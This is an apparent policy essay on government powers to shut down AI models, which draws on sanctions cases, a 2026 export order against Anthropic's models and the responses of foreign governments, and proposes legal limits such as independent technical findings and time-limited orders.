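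Who disconnected Khan's account is still in dispute. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection and had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft's denial is consistent with Khan's disconnection if he was the only person at the court who lost an account.

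In February 2026 Microsoft's Hugh Milward gave evidence to the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft suggested that responding to the sanction had been the court's decision. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record. Microsoft still maintains that the court decides which users have access.

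Washington sanctioned eleven ICC officials, the later ones for their part in investigations concerning Palestine and Afghanistan. It fairly clearly wanted the court to drop those investigations, but so far the sanctions haven't achieved that. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, says the prosecutor's office slowed down for a few months while staff worked out what was still legal, but the investigations continue. The court has since announced that it will replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source product.

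Sanctions on the whole court, which Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025, would be far more serious. Thorne expects they would halt its work. The court stores and analyses evidence with American software, and an anonymous source in the same article says it could also have trouble paying staff and running its security. The court can't replace all its systems as quickly as the prosecutor could replace an email account.

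Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft, runs about 8% of India's refining capacity. After the EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, Microsoft cut off the company's email, its Teams accounts and its access to some of its own data. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported.

Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Rediff's own news site reported that the court issued a notice on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

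The EU wanted to put pressure on Russia over Ukraine, but no published account describes a demand that Nayara could have met to get its email back. The cutoff achieved nothing as leverage. The refinery had to reduce production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case is more useful as evidence of how companies behave under sanctions. A company that risks large fines for serving the wrong customer has a good reason to cut off more service than the sanctions require, and the customer may never learn whether a government asked for the cutoff.

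These cases broadly fit the bargaining model. Pressure worked fastest against a country at war that could not replace within days what it had lost, and cutting off email had the weakest results. But the sample is biased because it includes only visible shutoffs. If a government gives in to a private threat, the service stays on and there may be nothing to report.

### Whether Europe's fears are overblown

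*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that Europeans have misread the June order, and that officials were reacting hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had. It adds that the White House could coerce its allies more cheaply than by making America's most profitable companies stop serving customers.

The argument about self-harm is well supported. Fishman describes how Trump announced a 25% tariff on Canada, which depends heavily on the United States because it sends more than 75% of its exports there and can't quickly sell them elsewhere. But one economist estimated that the tariff would cost each American household about $700, and the administration soon exempted most Canadian goods. By December 2025 the average tariff on Canada was 3.1%, the lowest among the main US trading partners. Cutting the whole EU off from American AI would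 probably run into the same problem, since the AI companies would lose one of their largest markets.

Cheaper tools such as tariffs may not be good substitutes for a shutdown. The United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country facing American tariffs can often sell elsewhere. Brazil and China both set export records in 2025 despite the tariffs. Officials who find that tariffs don't work may look for a more effective tool.

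Reiners's argument also mostly concerns carrying out a shutdown, but much of a threat's value is that it can win a concession without one, so the sender loses no sales. The cost of a real shutdown makes the target think one is less likely, but in the earlier example a country that needs 30 days to switch should give in even if it puts the probability at only 25%. The threat doesn't have to be spoken, because after June a trade negotiator from a dependent country already knows what Washington can do.

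Fishman distinguishes deterrence, which threatens a loss to stop a country from doing something, from compellence, which uses a loss to make it change what it is already doing. A government that wants to deter should encourage other countries to depend on its technology and keep the threat in reserve. Commerce Secretary Lutnick once defended selling chips to China by saying it would get the Chinese "addicted" to them. Under this strategy, the United States would promote its AI abroad and almost never switch it off, so observers could infer little about its intentions from the rarity of shutdowns.

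Reiners does not deny that Washington wants some leverage. The same article says Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology while "reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient". When the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked above all for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. He did not receive even an informal guarantee.

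Washington's refusal to guarantee that it would never cut Europe off doesn't prove that it plans to use its leverage. Such a promise would be unwise if it applied even when a model was attacking hospitals. But an exception for safety emergencies would solve that problem, and nothing in Reiners's account suggests that American officials offered one.

A government can also apply pressure without shutting anything down. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same American systems. The Economist expects something similar, and compares it to how the United States kept the F-22 fighter jet for itself and sold the F-35 to its allies. Delaying a country's access to the newest model would hurt it less than a shutdown, but it would also do much less harm to the sender, because providers would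 keep selling the older version and officials could plausibly describe the delay as a security review.

Reiners is probably right that a complete cutoff of Europe is unlikely. That is less reassuring for a small country, a single foreign company, or anyone whose security depends on having the latest model.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A government can also use a shutdown power to pressure companies at home. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how it might do so, though the dispute did not involve a shutdown order.

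The military and intelligence agencies relied on Claude, but Anthropic's contract terms barred them from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. According to the R Street Institute, Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

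This case seems to have both marks of coercion, because the loss was tied to a demand and meeting the demand would not have made Claude any safer. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier who decides how the military may use a product is a kind of supply risk. That might be a reason to buy from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to use a label previously reserved for foreign companies such as Huawei.

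Gantt agrees with Anthropic's two limits and calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power", but objects to a private company setting them. Voters can't remove Anthropic's board, a new chief executive could quietly drop the limits, and Congress may feel less need to act while a contract seems to be solving the problem. These are good reasons for Congress to write the limits into law, but they don't justify punishing a company for offering terms that, as Gantt says, it has every legal right to set.

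When the export order arrived, Anthropic had been fighting the designation in court for three months, according to the R Street Institute, and had asked a federal appeals court to suspend it. Rozenshtein considered the designation "legally dubious", more so than the export order. OpenAI, a direct competitor, also criticised the designation.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers, whom a shutdown order would have taken away too. In terms of the bargaining model, the designation hurt the company less than giving up its limits would have, but losing its main product worldwide might have hurt it more. Three months is also a long time for a company whose customers can move to a rival in days, so even one that expects to win in court might give in first.

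### Rivals' products and rivals' complaints

Political favouritism is hardest to rule out when the government treats similar products differently. The R Street Institute says that the jailbreak that prompted the June order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. Officials justified the difference by saying that the model underlying Fable 5 was more capable than its rivals, but they have not published the assessment that would support this.

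Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later in June. This is some evidence against simple hostility to Anthropic, but "extended" is a little strong. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using, while OpenAI limited its release at the government's request before the public had the model, so no existing customer lost anything.

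Amazon's part in the episode shows how hard it is to judge a complaint by its source. As Rozenshtein points out, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes its warning more believable than one from a pure competitor. But Amazon also develops its own models, and it may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* treats the episode mainly as a warning to allies about depending on the United States. Companies could draw a lesson from it too, because officials took a competitor's product offline for 18 days soon after other companies telephoned them about it.

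A company could abuse a government's shutdown power without lying. Every leading model can be jailbroken in some way, so the company could report a real flaw in a rival's model, exaggerate its importance and try to win over the customers who lost their service. It would probably keep some of those customers even if the complaint later turned out to be trivial. The rival would have a strong reason to respond in kind, and officials could end up receiving many accurate but misleading reports from companies that stand to gain from a shutdown.

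Foreign competitors benefited from the June order as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that its customers could use it regardless of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call such announcements a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have had its model almost ready before the order, since training a leading model takes much longer than a day.

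### Thresholds written by the companies they bind

Companies can also try to shape the power before anyone uses it. Anthropic proposed a threshold in its draft bill that would almost certainly have ruled out the June order against the company.

That could be self-interest, a sensible response to abuse, or both. In an essay published days before the June order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein quotes him asking in the same essay for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". So Anthropic did not invent its general position to win the argument over Fable 5, but it took that position after the Pentagon's designation, when it already had good reason to worry about favouritism.

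A high threshold still serves the commercial interest of every leading developer by protecting its revenue. That includes Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public. Gantt points out that public shareholders make costly principles harder to keep, and quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who said the company had loosened its safety policy because it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same pressure would apply to a company deciding how easily the government should be able to stop its best-selling product.

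A company can also gain from rules that its rivals can't follow. If a law required every developer to be able to switch off all copies of its model, providers of hosted models could easily comply, but developers that publish their weights couldn't. The law would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. It would also make customers more dependent on hosted models, so future shutdown threats would be more effective.

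Legislators still need the AI companies' help, because few outsiders know how these models fail or how quickly an engineer can stop one. But the companies would lose money whenever the government ordered a shutdown, so they have a reason to want the threshold for shutdowns to be high. Officials have the opposite incentive, because a low threshold gives them more power over the companies and their foreign customers.

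## How dependent countries respond, and what that does to safety

Within two days of the June order, foreign leaders were citing it as a reason to rely less on American AI. Their response affects safety because the surest protection against a foreign shutdown is a system that no foreign government can stop, even in an emergency.

### What foreign governments said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had "done anything wrong", but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Canada has few suppliers to fall back on. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) estimates that three American companies receive about 85% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and that another three account for roughly 88% of businesses' use of general-purpose models.

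At the G7 summit in France three days later, President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reported that Macron also promised more funding for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

Some members of the European Parliament went further. Christophe Grudler, for one, says in The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* that the episode showed the United States has a real kill switch and is "more than willing to use it". The first claim is fair, but a single order that officials withdrew after 18 days is weak evidence for the second.

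India's IT ministry began testing critical software with other frontier models, which S. Krishnan, its most senior civil servant, described as 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, attributes the move to American restrictions on Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had lifted the licence requirement by then, but foreign partners were still waiting for the model. Krishnan said India was still seeking access but could not wait for it.

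Several companies and one city government offered alternatives within days. Chinese and Japanese firms advertised models free of American export controls, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers to "control their fate" with open-weight models.

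The largest government programmes predate the order, but the order gave these governments a much better argument for them. DigiconAsia dates the European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package to 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. Carney launched Canada's $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

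### Washington's reply

On 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent talking points to American diplomats worldwide. According to The Straits Times, the cable said there was "no government 'magic button'" and that neither pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology nor testing it for 30 days before release was a kill switch. It did not mention Anthropic or the June order.

The denial is accurate in a narrow sense, since officials could not switch the models off themselves in June and had to send a letter. But Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving the letter. "Pausing narrow uses" is also a poor description of an order that covered every use of both models by every foreigner.

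Rubio also asked diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources. One talking point about American-built infrastructure was "They build it. It's yours." A country that buys a data centre does own it, but it would still get the best American models as a service, with the provider keeping the weights.

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, imagines forty governments each paying for a national model in a market too small to support one. By the time they had copied last year's breakthrough, he argues, American companies would have moved on. He thinks a country should instead pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something new, and buy the rest from trusted partners. He gives the example of 5G, where the United States had no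 company that made the core radio equipment, so it bought from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the network.

The argument about cost is strong, and most countries probably shouldn't try to build a frontier model. The 5G comparison is weaker, because a radio mast that an American operator has bought keeps working if the seller's government turns hostile, at least until it needs parts or updates, whereas a hosted model can stop the same day. Reiners objects that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty. Helberg does recognise the danger when the supplier is China. ISAS's *India and the United States* quotes Helberg describing America's technology partnerships with India as a rejection of "weaponised dependency".

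Past American conduct makes the reassurance harder to believe. Edward Fishman told Reuters that the safety concerns behind the June order were understandable, but an administration using tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies would struggle to convince them.

### The search for assurances

Allied governments first tried to get an exemption. On the sidelines of the G7's opening dinner, delegates discussed with Lutnick giving "trusted partners" access to the restricted models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomatic source quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress on Mythos within weeks. But The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI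 models* described the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed, and no later account reports a deal.

If companies rather than countries qualify, American officials could admit a French bank and leave out the French government, or drop one firm without openly breaking a promise to France.

The EU failed to get guaranteed access to American chips and models when it joined Pax Silica, but it did get some assurance about its own exports. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections to joining after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Even without guaranteed access, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

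The EU might do better if it offered something in return. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* suggests making access to European manufacturing conditional on access to frontier models. ASML's machines are the obvious candidate, but the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of withholding them, and the member states would have to agree on when to do so.

After meeting Helberg at the Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June, Krishnan said the Americans had mentioned that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). Fable 5 was still offline in India that day. The promise, as Krishnan recalled it, also wouldn't cover a model that India had never received, such as Mythos 5. No text of the promise has been published, and Krishnan said in the same conversation that India needed at least three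 or four trusted suppliers.

Indian commentators want clearer terms. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least a transparent framework. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, warned that case-by-case approval could turn access into "a bilateral bargaining tool".

A guarantee would matter more now than in June, when American customers also lost access to the models. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which could let it carry out a similar order against foreigners alone.

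### Four ways to depend less

A country that can't get a guarantee can use several suppliers, build its own models, run published weights on its own machines, or build data centres under its own control. All four need advanced chips, and RBC puts Nvidia's share of that market at 80–90%. The costs and times in the table are rough.

| Route | Cost | Time | Dependence on US chips |
|---|---|---|---|
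| Several suppliers | Separate testing and integration for each | Weeks to months | Unchanged, since most suppliers use them |
| Domestic model | Hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading one | Years | High: training needs many thousands of chips |
| Open-weight model run locally | Servers and staff | Days to install, months to test and certify | Moderate: chips already bought keep working, but most replacements are American |
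| Sovereign data centre | Billions of dollars for a large one | Years | High, unless the country accepts weaker chips |

**Several suppliers.** A hospital with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have got through June fairly easily, because the order named only Anthropic's models. But having two American suppliers would not protect it against an order aimed at a whole country. Canadian businesses already have three main suppliers of models, so a fourth American one would help them little. India's software testing is the clearest case of a government using a second supplier, though Krishnan did not say which models it chose or who hosts them.

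**Domestic models.** Canada's whole strategy costs less than half a percent of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026, and that money also has to pay for a supercomputer and a campaign to raise business use of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, says in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that, with rare exceptions, developers in France have very few chances to work at the frontier. It still thinks giving up on model development would be risky.

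Many governments are taking the cheaper route of adapting an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. People can already use these models, so they are better evidence of how countries are responding than a funding promise is. But their builders will depend on Alibaba's future releases if they want to keep up.

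**Running open-weight models locally** gives the most protection for the least money. Gupta reports that Indian companies are increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen for use on domestic infrastructure, but the article gives no count of companies that have adopted them. Companies that do switch may not switch back, because they would have to repeat the performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification.

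**Sovereign data centres** have attracted the largest announcements but offer less protection than their name suggests. The French council warns that hosting data and computing power on French soil would not stop Washington from shutting down an American service, though it might give France something to bargain with. It also says the new data centres won't solve the problem if most of their capacity goes to American companies.

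The EU's plans include "AI gigafactories" and a law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of sovereignty. Critics cited in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* say Europe remains years behind. The French council thinks governments have done more to increase supply than demand, and wants public bodies to favour European products when they buy.

The United States offers a competing route through its American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies selling AI abroad can get financing support and preferential export licensing under the program, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A country that accepts one of their packages could have a working system sooner and more cheaply, but the seller would be subject to the government that issued the June order.

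### How fear of a cutoff weakens the switch

Each customer who leaves for safety's sake is acting sensibly, but together they make the switch less useful in an emergency:

1. A government shuts down a model, or keeps the right to do so for any reason.
2. Foreign customers cannot tell whether the next order will be about safety or a trade dispute, so they prepare for both.
3. The customers with the most to lose move to models running on machines beyond that government's reach.
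4. When one of those models causes trouble, there is no single company for the government to order.
5. Officials look for a control that reaches further, such as a licence built into chips, and this gives the remaining customers another reason to leave.

Suppose a switch covers 90% of capable systems, and ten incidents a year are spread evenly across all of them. Each incident would do $1 billion of harm, and a prompt shutdown would avert half of it. The switch can reach nine of the ten incidents, which reduces the total harm from $10 billion to $5.5 billion. If customers leave and coverage falls to 60%, four incidents are out of reach instead of one, and the total harm is $7 billion. That is an increase of more than a quarter, even though no system has become more dangerous.

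The even spread is a reasonable assumption for runaway agents and other accidents, which can begin wherever people use AI, but not for deliberate attackers, who can choose a system outside the switch's reach. The first 10% was already enough for them, so they gain from the migration mainly if the extra demand pays for better open-weight models.

A customer's AI can still be shut down after the customer leaves an American provider. If a Spanish hospital moves to a model hosted in France, French or European officials can order a shutdown. If it runs published weights on its own server, its staff can turn off that copy. But in the second case, no one can stop thousands of copies with one order, and the hospital loses the provider's monitoring, which might have detected the trouble first. Safeguards may be weaker too. CEPA notes that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and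 are beyond the reach of American export controls.

### Whether users have moved since June

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) it handles. Chinese models were gaining share well before the order, and most of the popular ones are open-weight. They had more than 30% of the traffic every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% the year before, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put Chinese developers at 52% of the volume in its top-nine ranking in mid-April. Shortly before the order, the investor Tunguz calculated that open-weight models from all countries had 69.1% of the traffic that could be classified as open or closed.

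The later figures, in trillions of tokens a week, come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
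| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |

The columns don't add up to the total because the November figures for each country cover only the nine busiest models, and the earlier figures probably leave out some models too. The Chinese lead has clearly grown. American volume barely changed between September and November while Chinese volume rose by about 80%, so most of the shift came from new use of Chinese models rather than from customers abandoning American ones.

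The June order probably had little to do with the shift to Chinese models. By November they had led for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began in early May, before the order. The Decoder quotes an OpenRouter employee who says Chinese open-source models cost 60–90% less. One start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. According to The Decoder, the Chinese gains came among American companies, which have no reason to fear an order against foreigners. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also found in July that companies were already switching to cheaper models.

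OpenRouter's figures could also miss the most important migration, because they exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and models that organisations run on their own machines. If a ministry moved its work from Claude to a model on its own server, the move would not appear. Open-weight traffic on OpenRouter is also not necessarily beyond a government's reach, since the models may be hosted in the United States.

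There is no good evidence yet that fear of a cutoff has moved many users. Anthropic does treat it as a business risk, warning in its share prospectus that measures like the June order could happen again and harm its standing with customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But prospectuses list almost every conceivable risk. If price explains most of the shift away from American models, American promises of continued access would do little to reverse it, and the kill switch will still cover fewer users.

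### Fallbacks and the American lead

Diversification can also make a shutdown safer to order. In the earlier example, a $200 million outage was worthwhile if the danger was at least 4% likely to be real. If hospitals and banks had working fallbacks that halved the cost, the threshold would drop to 2%, and officials could act sooner. Fallbacks also make customers harder to coerce.

This works best if attackers can't use the same fallback. Suppose the fallback is an open-weight model almost as good as the one officials want to stop, so a shutdown would avert only 2% of the harm. The outage still does half as much damage, but the danger now has to be at least 50% likely to justify a shutdown. A second hosted provider in another country would serve the hospital equally well and could refuse the attacker. Krishnan's three or four trusted suppliers are therefore a safer fallback than a downloaded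 model, provided they are not all subject to the same government.

The other reassurance is that the most capable models are still mostly American and hosted. In May the US Commerce Department's testing centre estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind, according to The Decoder. Yicai Global says non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for the tasks customers pay most for, despite the Chinese lead in traffic. European leaders also want to keep using American models. At the G7, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best ones.

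That lead lets an American order cut off access to the newest dangerous abilities, but only for a while. If the eight-month gap holds, an ability that first appears in a hosted American model in June will be available in published weights the following February. A shutdown between those dates can give people time to repair the software that the model could attack. After February, the order would stop one provider's customers while everyone else still had access to the same ability, as Anthropic said had already happened with the flaws in Amazon's report.

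## Rules that could keep a shutdown power to safety

Foreign customers would have less reason to move beyond the reach of an American kill switch if the law limited its use to real emergencies. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein wrote in the legal journal Lawfare that if Washington was going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process. In October, Klaassen and Frazier complained in the same journal that it was still unclear what a kill switch would shut off. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, offer more detailed proposals. The administration could adopt many of these rules itself, but the next one could drop them just as easily, so these authors want Congress to write them into law.

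### An independent technical finding

The Atlantic Council proposes letting the Commerce Department's export control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bureau is not mainly a testing body, and the center tests models but can't restrict them. Under this rule, a phone call from a rival company's chief executive would no longer be enough for the bureau to act.

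The commerce secretary can dismiss the centre's leaders at any time and also signs the orders. Rasser would therefore build an independent agency around the centre, with leaders on fixed terms and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Critics expect companies to capture any such agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because the outcome in June depended on which executive could reach which cabinet secretary. That is fair, but industry influence over an agency can last for decades, whereas the June order lasted 18 days.

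Rasser allows 72 hours for an emergency review. The reviewers would check one claim against tests they had run before the model's release, which is much quicker than evaluating a model from scratch. The centre has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received around $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

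Seventy-two hours is too long to wait for a finding during an attack. In the earlier hospital example, an attack doing $5 million of damage an hour would do $360 million in that time. Officials should be able to act first, with the finding due within 72 hours. If someone reports a jailbreak that nobody is known to have used, officials can usually wait for the finding before acting.

Officials could evade the rule by asking testers only whether a jailbreak works, because the answer will nearly always be yes. The law should require testers to assess how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

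The Atlantic Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before a suspension. That goes too far, because a model that can help make a pathogen could not be suspended until people were already ill. The Council more usefully warns that companies may stop sharing what they know if their disclosures to the centre can trigger enforcement. It therefore wants the threshold for a review not to depend on what companies volunteer.

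### Published reasons and equal treatment

After the June order, Just Security suggested that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar flaws. Publishing the steps at the start would do the most to prevent coercion, because everyone could see if officials later asked the company for something else.

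Publication could reveal sensitive information, but officials could give the general reason at once and withhold the technical details until the company has fixed the problem. They could still evade the rule by giving a reason too vague to check, such as the mere risk of diversion cited in Lutnick's letter. A useful rule would require officials to state the estimated harm and report the results of running the same test on other models.

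Those results would also help enforce equal treatment. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five senators asked how the administration would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities. The digital rights group EFF argues that the government has repeatedly singled out Anthropic, and reports that a court issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions on the company.

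Running a known jailbreak on several hosted models takes little time, but deciding which models are comparable is harder. Officials defended the June order by saying that the model underlying Fable 5 was more capable than its rivals, and a vague rule would let them make that claim every time. If a strict rule required them to treat every model with the same flaw alike, they could comply by shutting them all down. The law should instead make them explain in writing why they restricted one model and not the others.

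### Orders aimed at a dangerous function

An order could require a model to stop doing something dangerous, such as writing working attack code, for all users, wherever they live. An order to stop serving foreigners would not fit this description. The danger of an answer rarely depends on the reader's nationality, so a government with a safety reason should seldom need to mention nationality in its order.

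Maldonado similarly proposes adding safeguards around the specific behaviour while the company works on a fix. Anthropic's new classifier did this, but took weeks to arrive. A cruder filter would have been quicker, but would have blocked even more of defenders' work.

The rule needs an exception for accounts that are causing harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as posing certain risks, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. That power is sensible when used against a criminal's account, but the bill doesn't forbid an official to describe all traffic from one country as a use pattern. A better clause would require evidence of what each account, or group of accounts acting together, had done.

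An official could also shut off a function that mainly one country needs. If only a few countries build advanced chipmaking machines, ordering AI systems to stop helping design the machines would hurt those countries and almost nobody else. The technical finding would therefore have to show that the function itself was dangerous.

### The least disruptive measure and a fallback

Rasser sets out four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to criminals could stay available with narrower access and more logging. If a model had a high-risk capability and people could bypass its safeguards, the agency could impose temporary restrictions and controlled access. Only an acute national security threat would justify an emergency order. For jailbreaks, Maldonado would use a routine from software security. The government would tell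 the company about the flaw in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair it. Regulators would escalate only if the repair failed.

If officials had to try each level in turn and wait six hours to see whether it worked, they would reach the fourth level only after 18 hours of attack. The law should let them start at any level if they have reason to think the lower ones won't work. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest a similar standard, asking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident.

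Officials could still exaggerate. In June they described a cyber weapon, while Anthropic described a few minor flaws. Maldonado wants a standard rating system for jailbreaks, like the one for software vulnerabilities, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators and developers.

Requiring the least disruptive measure can make coercion easier if it is the only safeguard. Maldonado points to the return of Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US institutions as proof that narrower options existed. That was less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown, but a list of approved organisations is also the best tool for cutting off one country. The rule therefore has to require the measure aimed most narrowly at the danger, rather than the one that affects the fewest people.

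Hospitals and utilities could also keep using an earlier model when officials shut down the current one. The Kill Switch Act would only make the Secretary consider whether to require that companies be able to move work that depends on a model to a backup or an earlier version. A firm requirement would make an outage less harmful and less useful as a threat. In the earlier bargaining example, an outage cost a country $50 million a day and the sender wanted a concession worth $300 million. If a fallback cut the cost to $10 million a day, a country that needed ten days to switch suppliers would lose $100 million by refusing, which is less than the concession, so it would refuse.

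Falling back to an older model takes computing power and regular testing. It doesn't help if the older model has the same flaw. This is quite possible, since Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code in one of the disputed cases. Officials could also defeat the fallback's purpose by naming every model a company offers in a shutdown order, or by letting only domestic hospitals use the fallback. Officials should have to justify each model they name, and the requirement has to cover foreign hospitals too.

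### Ending an order

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Rasser proposes that an order lapse if officials miss the deadline for validating the danger or for writing a determination. Either rule would prevent an order from staying in force just because nobody had acted to lift it.

Officials should have to show that the danger remains, which is a slightly better test than "new evidence" because an unrepaired flaw is as dangerous on day 31 as on day 30. Unless the law bars a second order on the same facts, officials could avoid the test by letting an order lapse and issuing an identical one the next morning.

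Thirty days is also too long to prevent much coercion. In the bargaining example, the sender could win only in the first four days, after which the target had less to lose by holding out. A 72-hour limit on any order without a technical finding would prevent more coercion, because the target would lose at most $150 million in that time, half the cost of the concession.

A ban on tying restoration to unrelated demands addresses coercion most directly. The shutdown order would list its conditions, each condition would have to reduce the stated danger, and the order would end everywhere once the company met them. The ban would add no delay. The Atlantic Council makes a similar proposal, asking Congress to define what the government may and may not demand of AI developers.

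Officials can easily evade the ban by leaving an order in force, without stating a demand, until the other side works out what they want. In a letter from Senator Schiff's office, senators asked how the administration records changes that it asks a company to make, formally or informally, under the threat of export controls. Requiring officials to record every such request, and every conversation with a foreign government about restoring service, would at least leave evidence for a court or Congress. It would not settle the argument over demands that are partly about safety, such as Anthropic's promises about its future models.

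Maldonado wants companies to get written notice, time to respond and an appeal. The Kill Switch Act gives only the company a right to challenge an order. Users need that right too, because a company may prefer to settle quietly with its regulator. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued in June, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability.

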